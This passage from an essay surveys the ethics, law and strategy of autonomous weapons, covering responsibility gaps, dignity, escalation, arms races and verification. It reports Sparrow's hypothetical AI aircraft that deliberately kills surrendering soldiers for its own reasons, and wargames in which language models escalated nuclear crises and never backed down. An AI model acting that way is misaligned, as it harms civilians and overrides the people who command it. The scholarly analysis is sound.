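Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no error. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them for a reason of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument has five steps:

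1. A war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives cannot learn who killed them and why.
2. The programmers do not qualify. They may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they neither predicted nor controlled. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
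3. The commander does not qualify. The more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its choice.
4. The machine does not qualify, because punishment requires a being that can suffer. A robot that could suffer in the right way would be a person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier.
5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

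Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that no commander fully controls, but is too young to bear the blame for them. He expects machines to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible, not to every accident without a culprit. He also grants that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. His argument therefore doesn't cover the Harpy, and probably doesn't cover the launcher-hunting drone, because neither has reasons of its own for what it attacks. A system ordered only to weaken an enemy's air defences, which then worked out for itself what to attack, would be closer to the weapons he objects to.

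### Who could answer for the weapon

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the step about the commander. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation where the commander gave the order, and would not happen without the order. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and kills them. The commander did not control whether those particular soldiers died, because in a similar situation the drone might have found other targets or none. But the drone would not have been there without the order, so the commander controlled whether people in the region faced the risk.

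Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is plainly responsible. In another of his examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, but the climber and one ranger die. The leader may deserve no blame, but must still explain why the risk was worth taking.

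This is a good reply to Sparrow, who infers too quickly that people who don't control the machine's choice aren't responsible for the result. But it is fair to hold people responsible for a risk only if they could have known roughly how large it was. In the Air Force test, the software's scores greatly overstated its accuracy. A commander who relied on such scores would have accepted the risk believing it was much smaller than it was, and much of the responsibility would belong to whoever vouched for the scores.

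Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels, so a weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does. However, each share may become too small for anyone to act on. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, for example, found several causes, while the American investigation found no negligence.

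The opposite remedy is to concentrate responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Because that person volunteers, the arrangement is harder to call unfair to them. A defence minister could resign or apologise on this basis, but a court could not convict on it, because criminal law punishes people for what they themselves did and intended.

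Others think there is no new problem. *The Soldier's Share* (2023) treats the weapon as a tool, which can cause harm but can never deserve blame, and argues that existing moral ideas about war are enough to decide who is to blame. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a long line of weapons, including artillery and strategic bombers, that distance the people who use force from those who suffer it. It concludes that AI speeds up this trend without changing the moral structure. This view seems right for weapons that match objects to a profile, but it is weaker for the machine Sparrow imagined.

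### What a court would need to prove

To convict someone of a war crime, a court must normally find that they acted with a guilty state of mind. If a drone hunting for launchers hits a bus, whether the commander can be convicted depends largely on what the commander knew.

| What the commander did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Sent the drone in order to kill civilians | A war crime, with the drone as the means |
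| Knew that it often mistook buses for launchers, and sent it over a busy road anyway | A war crime if recklessness is enough |
| Failed to read a test report that would have revealed the problem | Negligence, which military or national law may punish but which is usually not a war crime |
| Relied on sound tests, in the conditions they covered | No crime |

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and courts differ on whether it is enough to convict someone of a war crime. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough for wilful attacks on civilians. But the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

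Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors can also charge commanders who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch pointed out that a machine cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent. Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, questioned in a 2013 report to the United Nations whether commanders would understand the programming well enough to justify criminal liability. In 2025 Human Rights Watch again saw obstacles to convicting operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand.

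But unpredictability can also count against a commander. An officer who knows that nobody can foresee what a weapon will attack, and releases it among civilians anyway, is knowingly taking a risk. The officer's best defence would be that superiors had approved the weapon, which would shift attention to the officials who signed the approval. In the American senior review, six officials sign, but the review can be waived.

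Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a machine did, although a person who did the same thing would be. This definition helps show where criminal law has a real gap. There is no gap when a drone fails to detect a gesture of surrender in thick smoke, because an infantryman might have made the same honest mistake without committing a crime. But software can also rate a school bus in clear daylight as a likely target. A soldier who fired at that bus could hardly plead an honest mistake. If a machine fired at it, and the commander, testers and programmers had all taken reasonable care, a court would have nobody to convict.

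Sometimes no one is held criminally responsible for deaths caused by ordinary weapons either. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital. Sparrow could reply that investigators at least had people to question. But investigators could also question whoever launched or approved an autonomous weapon, if records showed who those people were and what they had known.

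Compensation does not require a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it could not avoid responsibility by blaming software. But it owes compensation only if it broke a rule, and an honest mistake after careful checks may not break any. States sometimes pay without admitting liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Flight 655.

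Heyns wanted more emphasis on state responsibility, partly because victims would struggle to sue a manufacturer in a foreign country. If states had to pay for every wrong target their autonomous weapons hit, whoever was at fault, victims' families would get much of what they now lack, but armies would also have a reason not to look for mistakes.

### The argument from dignity

Compensating victims and naming everyone responsible would not satisfy critics who object to machines killing people at all. Heyns asked whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He believed that a person must make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. He argued that machines lack "morality and mortality", so they cannot understand what they take from the people they kill. His objection applied to killing enemy soldiers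 as well as civilians.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing war to a court. A trial is fair partly because the accused can question whether a rule fits the case, and Asaro thinks only people can properly judge such a challenge. He holds that each killing in war likewise requires a considered human decision, however accurate the machine, so even software that outperformed soldiers should only advise them.

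Asaro requires more than a person at a screen, because someone without enough time, training or information may be "no better than an automaton". The Israeli officers who reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve each name from Lavender would not meet this requirement, even though people ordered every strike.

The comparison with a court is weak, because human soldiers do not hear their enemies' side before they fire either. But a soldier can decide not to shoot a lawful target. George Orwell described doing this in the Spanish Civil War, when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers with both hands. A machine that matched the man to its target profile would have fired.

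In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) considers this loss of mercy the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from other objections, but he thinks other considerations easily outweigh it, so it doesn't justify a ban. That is plausible, since soldiers who are free to spare a lawful target can also kill an unlawful one out of anger. Heyns answered that soldiers can at least rise above the legal minimum, while a machine built to meet it cannot. Zając replies that this holds only if something stops machines from improving while human soldiers keep improving.

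Zając also rejects the idea that a machine's decisions are arbitrary no matter how well it obeys the law. A process that reliably spares civilians and the wounded must in some way respond to the differences that matter in law. If a machine doesn't respond to them, the problem is its accuracy.

### What "dignity" means

Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, notes that the concept of dignity has succeeded in international politics partly because it is open enough for fierce opponents to use the same word. He ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right to a minimum quality of life. He complains that people often call an act undignified when they mean only that it is wrong. Amanda Sharkey (2019) sets out his objections in detail in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and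 human dignity*.

Birnbacher argues that autonomous weapons can violate the dignity of civilians who live in constant dread of them, but that piloted drones and missiles can do the same. He leaves soldiers out of this argument because they know what war involves. Zając thinks this is a mistake. The law already protects soldiers from treachery and needless suffering, for example, so it is fair to ask whether it should also protect them from autonomous weapons.

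People at risk might care more about surviving than about what kills them. If crews would wrongly kill ten people in a district and machines would kill four, most residents would presumably choose the machines. Heyns called dignity an overriding consideration, which implies that the residents' preference should not settle the matter. One can defend this by noting that people cannot sign away every right, such as by selling themselves into slavery. But the ban on slavery protects the people it binds, whereas six more residents would die under a ban on the machines. Some Americans in the Nigerian village experiment preferred the more dangerous pilot, but they were not the ones at risk.

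The manner of death also matters. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and without care, so a more precise autonomous weapon might offend dignity less.

### Is a machine different from a shell?

Artillery shells, like autonomous weapons, cannot grasp what a life is. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves made a similar point in 2016 in a reply to Sparrow, who had argued in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy. They called the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* challenges opponents to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. So far, opponents have not agreed on one.

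A machine's lack of feeling is a weak explanation for why its killing would violate human dignity. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, argues that the capacity for emotion is not a morally relevant difference between human killers and machines. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, likewise finds that the main arguments do not show why being killed by a non-conscious machine must violate dignity. A bomber pilot, too, may feel nothing for the people below. *Crimes of Dispassion* treats this coldness as a danger in itself because systematic killing can lead to more violence, but that danger is at least as great when humans kill people from a list of names.

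Selection is a better candidate. A gunner who shells an enemy trench has judged that the soldiers in it are targets. When a machine searches for people, it compares them with a profile to select whom to kill, and nobody has made a judgment about the person it kills or the spot where that person is standing.

Landmines also kill people whom nobody has judged to be targets, and Heyns counted this among the reasons for banning them. An objection to autonomous weapons can be sound even if it applies to other weapons too. If killing without such a judgment is wrong, then anti-personnel mines are wrong for the same reason, and most states have banned them.

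The difference between an autonomous weapon and a shell is one of degree. Gunners sometimes fire at map coordinates without knowing who is there. A commander who sends an autonomous drone for ten minutes into a small area held only by enemy infantry may know more about whom it will kill than those gunners do.

### What the arguments imply for the criteria

The dignity argument most naturally supports a ban on machines that select people as targets, like the one the ICRC proposes. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that campaigners should rely on dignity rather than on the difficulty of telling civilians from soldiers. Better sensors could overcome that difficulty, and an argument based on it implies that machines may kill soldiers freely. Amanda Sharkey, who also supports a ban, thinks it wiser to combine several objections, because other weapons offend dignity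 too.

A ban that covered only attacks on people would be hard to justify by dignity alone. A drone that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, and nobody has considered them individually either. If that violates their dignity, the ban should extend to crewed vehicles and ships, leaving machines free to attack only things like missiles, drones and unattended radars. The difficulty of recognising who is a civilian, wounded or surrendering is a better reason for the narrower ban. But that makes the ban partly a rule about accuracy, so the case for it would weaken as machines improved.

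People who see the weapon as a tool and reject the dignity argument need no limits on its use beyond an accuracy requirement and existing law. They could accept a sentry gun that fires at people if it had proved accurate enough at its intended site. They would still need someone to be accountable for the claim that it was accurate enough.

The debate about responsibility therefore supports a more modest rule, that a named person must answer for each activation. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility in advance, recording what the weapon does and reviewing the recording after every lethal use. The named person could sign for the target profile, the area, the duration, the confidence threshold and the evidence behind it. They would be accepting responsibility for the risk, as in Himmelreich's account, because the weapon has not yet found a target for them to verify at launch.

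Investigators could then compare the results with the risk that the person accepted. Suppose an officer activates drones on evidence that 4% of their attacks will hit a wrong target. The officer should expect one mistake in 25 attacks. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of five or more is below 1 in 300, so five would suggest that the evidence was wrong or that conditions had changed. The records should show whether the officer, the testers or the supplier had reason to know this. An officer who activated 1,000 drones with one signature could know little about most of them, so the rule would also have to limit how much one person may sign for.

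## Do armed forces need these weapons, and do they make war more likely?

Commanders would have reason to resist a limit on how many weapons one person may sign for. They want autonomous weapons largely because such weapons can act faster, in greater numbers and further out of contact than people can manage.

### The military case

One reason armed forces may need these weapons is speed. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that an operator normally controls the Phalanx gun directly and turns on its automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, want a ban on autonomous weapons but describe similar time pressure in air combat. A remotely piloted aircraft loses time while signals travel to its operator and back, so an aircraft that decides on board could shoot first.

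Jamming creates a different need, for weapons that work without a communications link. Terminal guidance helps a drone that loses its link in the last seconds, but American planners expect to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications at all. Horowitz imagines a pilot launching a missile towards enemy aircraft. The missile then searches for a target with its own camera, and nobody can call it back. If the pilot had to approve the specific target, the missile would be useless whenever the link was down.

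Armies also have more drones than people to fly them. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month, according to CSIS, and it can take several people to carry out a strike with one small drone. Keeping soldiers away from the fighting saves lives and effort too. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, 155 aircraft took part in rescuing its two-person crew.

Finally, a country that forgoes these weapons may face another that uses them. Scharre (2018) quotes Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in 2016: "Others are going to do it." Kendall thought the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it refused to follow.

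### How much autonomy each reason justifies

The need for speed justifies supervised defence against missiles, but it doesn't always rule out human approval. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms each target. Scharre doubts that autonomous weapons would have much military use against people, because attackers on foot are slow enough for a defender to approve each shot.

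Remote control is enough to keep soldiers out of danger. A shortage of operators justifies software that flies the drones and proposes targets. If one person oversees 20 drones and each drone proposes a target every half hour, the operator has 90 seconds for each proposal. That may be enough time to assess a launcher in an empty desert, but it probably isn't enough for a target in a town, where the army would need more operators or fewer drones.

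Jamming is the best argument for going further. Scharre lists three things an uncrewed vehicle could do when it loses contact:

- attack only targets that people have already approved;
- do the same, but also use limited force to defend itself;
- attack any suitable target it finds.

He was not convinced that armed forces needed the last of these for offensive missions. Jamming rarely blocks all communications, and a person in a nearby aircraft could approve targets over a jam-resistant short-range link.

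Since Scharre wrote, the war in Ukraine has shown how badly jamming can disrupt cheap drones, which may not be able to carry such a link. Both armies there also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps an operator in control despite jamming, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy works best on "cleaner" battlefields, such as the open sea or the air. A missile searching for bombers meets that condition much better than a tank driving through a city.

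### Would leaders start wars more readily?

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes what it describes as an optimistic assumption that these weapons will not increase civilian casualties in a given war. It then examines the indirect harm they could still do, such as making wars more frequent because leaders risk less at home when few of their own soldiers die.

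RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make an attack more attractive by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each is small. The weapons can also discourage an attack if they make a defender's promise to fight more believable. The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in an imagined scenario. That is some evidence against the idea that voters restrain leaders mainly out of fear for their own troops, but it comes from a single scenario in a country where people may hesitate to criticise a war.

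Uncrewed weapons may also make a confrontation easier to contain. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them all a crisis in which a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and none responded with an attack. The other three learned that four Americans had died on board, and all three planned airstrikes. Most of these teams also sent troops to recover the bodies.

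Seven teams are too few to support statistical conclusions, and they played against a script rather than an opponent. The drone in the scenario was also remotely piloted and unarmed, so the game did not test what happens when a machine kills someone by mistake. The teams held back because nobody had died, but if an autonomous drone sank a patrol boat, the boat's country would have deaths to avenge.

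Overestimating these weapons could matter more than any of this. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often begin when an aggressor expects a new technology to bring a quick and easy victory. A leader who believed an inflated accuracy figure could start a war because of it and discover the error only when the enemy changed the conditions.

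### When machines face each other

Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, and waiting could mean losing the swarm. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could make one side fire, and the other would fire back before anyone understood what had happened.

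People have stopped such errors when they had time. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have ordered a nuclear attack if he had passed on the warning. But he had minutes to consider it, and he used knowledge that the system lacked.

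RAND, an American research organisation, examined the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. This is worrying because a government might loosen its criteria to send a message rather than to hit more targets. RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game can show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they would happen.

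Newer games put AI in the place of national leaders. Kenneth Payne had three language models play out nuclear crises, and none chose accommodation or surrender, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. When one side crossed a nuclear threshold, the other escalated more often than it backed down. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) used a different game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and at first avoided war. The paper concludes that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate.

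A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) objects that games between AI models reveal little about nuclear crises that people control. The games reveal even less about a drone's targeting software, which doesn't weigh threats or write strategy. They would become relevant if commanders asked such models for advice during a crisis.

### The flash crash

Writers on autonomous weapons often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. As Scharre recounts, regulators concluded that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take hours to sell. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and pushed prices down further. Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Most analyses agree that automated trading at least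 made the fall worse.

The comparison is useful because rival traders, like rival armies, hide their software from each other, so nobody can test the programs together beforehand. Once the programs interact, they may act too fast for people to intervene.

War would in some respects be more dangerous than automated trading. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices fall too quickly, but no authority can suspend a battle. Sailors' deaths can't be reversed, whereas share prices can recover within the hour. Engineers can also learn from small crashes because trading programs interact every day, but opposing weapons may interact for the first time in a crisis.

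In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. A program can trade thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while a drone has to fly to its target and carries little ammunition. A hundred single-use drones can make at most a hundred attacks. A clash between swarms would therefore probably end when they ran out of drones or ammunition, unless people, or systems they had set to respond automatically, sent more weapons. The larger risk may be that leaders mistake an accidental clash for a planned attack and order an attack in response.

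### One fault in every copy

Scharre worries most that a software fault in one weapon is likely to exist in every weapon of the same type. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each day every drone has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it attack friendly forces. If the faults are unrelated, about 10 drones fail each day, and the army would quickly notice and ground the rest. If all the drones share one fault that a rare condition triggers, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 fail together. The average is 10 a day in both cases, but only the shared fault could destroy much of an army before anyone reacted. An enemy who discovered the trigger could also choose when the drones fail.

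Soldiers make mistakes too, but Scharre argues that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. This is true of individual misjudgments but less true of errors that people learn or inherit, such as the Patriot crews' trust in their computer or an out-of-date record that one reviewer after another approves.

The damage depends on what each weapon can do before somebody stops it. A faulty Harpy can destroy one wrong radar, while a drone that carries several missiles and returns to base could hit wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Armies can reduce the danger by limiting ammunition and flight time, running different software in different units and introducing updates gradually.

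Careful organisations can make dangerous machines much safer. The United States Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By Scharre's account, it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. He doubts that every army could apply such discipline to every autonomous weapon, and doing so would be especially hard for cheap drones that engineers revise every few weeks.

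### Spread to armed groups

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but autonomous weapons use cameras, processors and software that civilian companies already make, and thieves can copy the software. Altmann and Sauer thought in 2017 that it was already feasible to make a remotely controlled drone fire in response to a simple pattern. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State had used armed drones by then.

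Poor accuracy would not deter a group that wants to kill civilians. It could set its drones to attack anything shaped like a person, which is far easier than telling a soldier from a shepherd. Massacres have usually required many people willing to take part, but with enough autonomous drones, a few people could attack a crowd or a town. Jamming the control link would not stop the drones.

They would still have to obtain the drones and explosives, move them and launch them without attracting attention. Altmann and Sauer note that very small drones can carry only a few hundred grams, and that nets, lasers and microwaves may stop some of them. These obstacles make a large attack difficult but not impossible. A treaty between states would not bind such groups, though it could reduce the number of finished weapons they could steal or buy.

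### The race as a problem of cooperation

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether a person must approve every attack ("strict") or not ("loose"). The table ranks the outcomes for one of them, with 4 as the best.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side is strict** | 3 | 1 |
| **Own side is loose** | 4 | 2 |

Being loose is better whatever the rival does. If the rival ranks the outcomes the same way, both end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone can't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

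But a government that fears accidental war may like mutual restraint best. Swapping the 3 and the 4 reflects this preference, and makes being strict the better choice if the rival is strict too. If the numbers measure how much a country values each outcome, rather than just ranking them, it should stay strict as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Two countries with these preferences could both loosen their criteria only because each expected the other to. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, took roughly this view in 2016. He said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but might have to decide how to compete with a rival that did.

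Opposing armies sometimes have no shared interest in limiting their weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that a mutual limit on drones in Ukraine, for example, might favour one side.

The race argument is also stronger for some criteria than for others. In a fight between two aircraft, the one that waits for its operator may lose because the other didn't wait. But when an army sets a strict confidence threshold for attacking launchers, some launchers escape, and its rival's threshold doesn't affect how many. A rival's carelessness about hitting lorries is therefore a poor reason for an army to lower its own threshold.

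There is little evidence on how governments respond to a rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023, run as a randomised trial, in which the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. It could still affect decisions about what to buy, which take years. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races inside an existing rivalry, like the one between the United States and China, have been associated with a markedly higher probability of war. That may be partly because countries arm when they already expect to fight, and the paper calls it "genuinely open" whether competition in AI makes a war between great powers more likely.

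### When restraint has held

Armies gave up little under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers for everything else. The superpowers gave up more under Cold War limits on missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles, but both feared a nuclear war, and each could count much of the other's hardware.

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let states count each other's weapons through detailed inspections, but this did not keep Russia participating once relations soured. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and ended it completely in 2015. States seem to keep limiting their weapons when they give up little or share a strong fear, can detect violations, and still value the agreement for political reasons.

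A broad ban on autonomous weapons would satisfy few of these conditions. Narrower limits have a better chance. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between leading powers to keep swarms apart and to rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, though they doubt states would give up that much capability. Fear of accidental nuclear war has led states to accept limits before, and other countries can at least observe how close a swarm comes. CNAS (2024) recommends measures between the United States and China to prevent dangerous incidents with uncrewed vehicles, and notes that two countries may adopt a norm more easily than a large group would.

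### Checking a limit that lies in software

Inspectors can count missiles, but the only difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may be a software setting. No state is likely to let a rival read its weapons' software, and even if one did, engineers could change the setting back minutes after the inspectors left.

Altmann and Sauer therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Each weapon system would have a "glass box", a recorder whose design everyone knows. It would work as follows:

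1. The state keeps a record of the sensor data and commands just before and during each attack.
2. The box stores the time and a hash, a short code computed from the record. Any change to the record would produce a different code.
3. If another state suspects a violation, it asks for the record of that attack.
4. An international body checks the record against the hash and looks for the operator's decision.

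Such a record could show whether an operator approved the attack, what the operator saw and how many seconds passed before the approval, so inspectors could recognise when the approval was only a formality. But a state could leave the recorder out of some weapons, or claim that it had lost the record in the fighting. A loitering munition also destroys any recorder on board when it strikes. If jamming has cut the munition's link, the control station has a record of the operator's last command but not of what the weapon did next. A machine is most likely to have chosen the target in these attacks.
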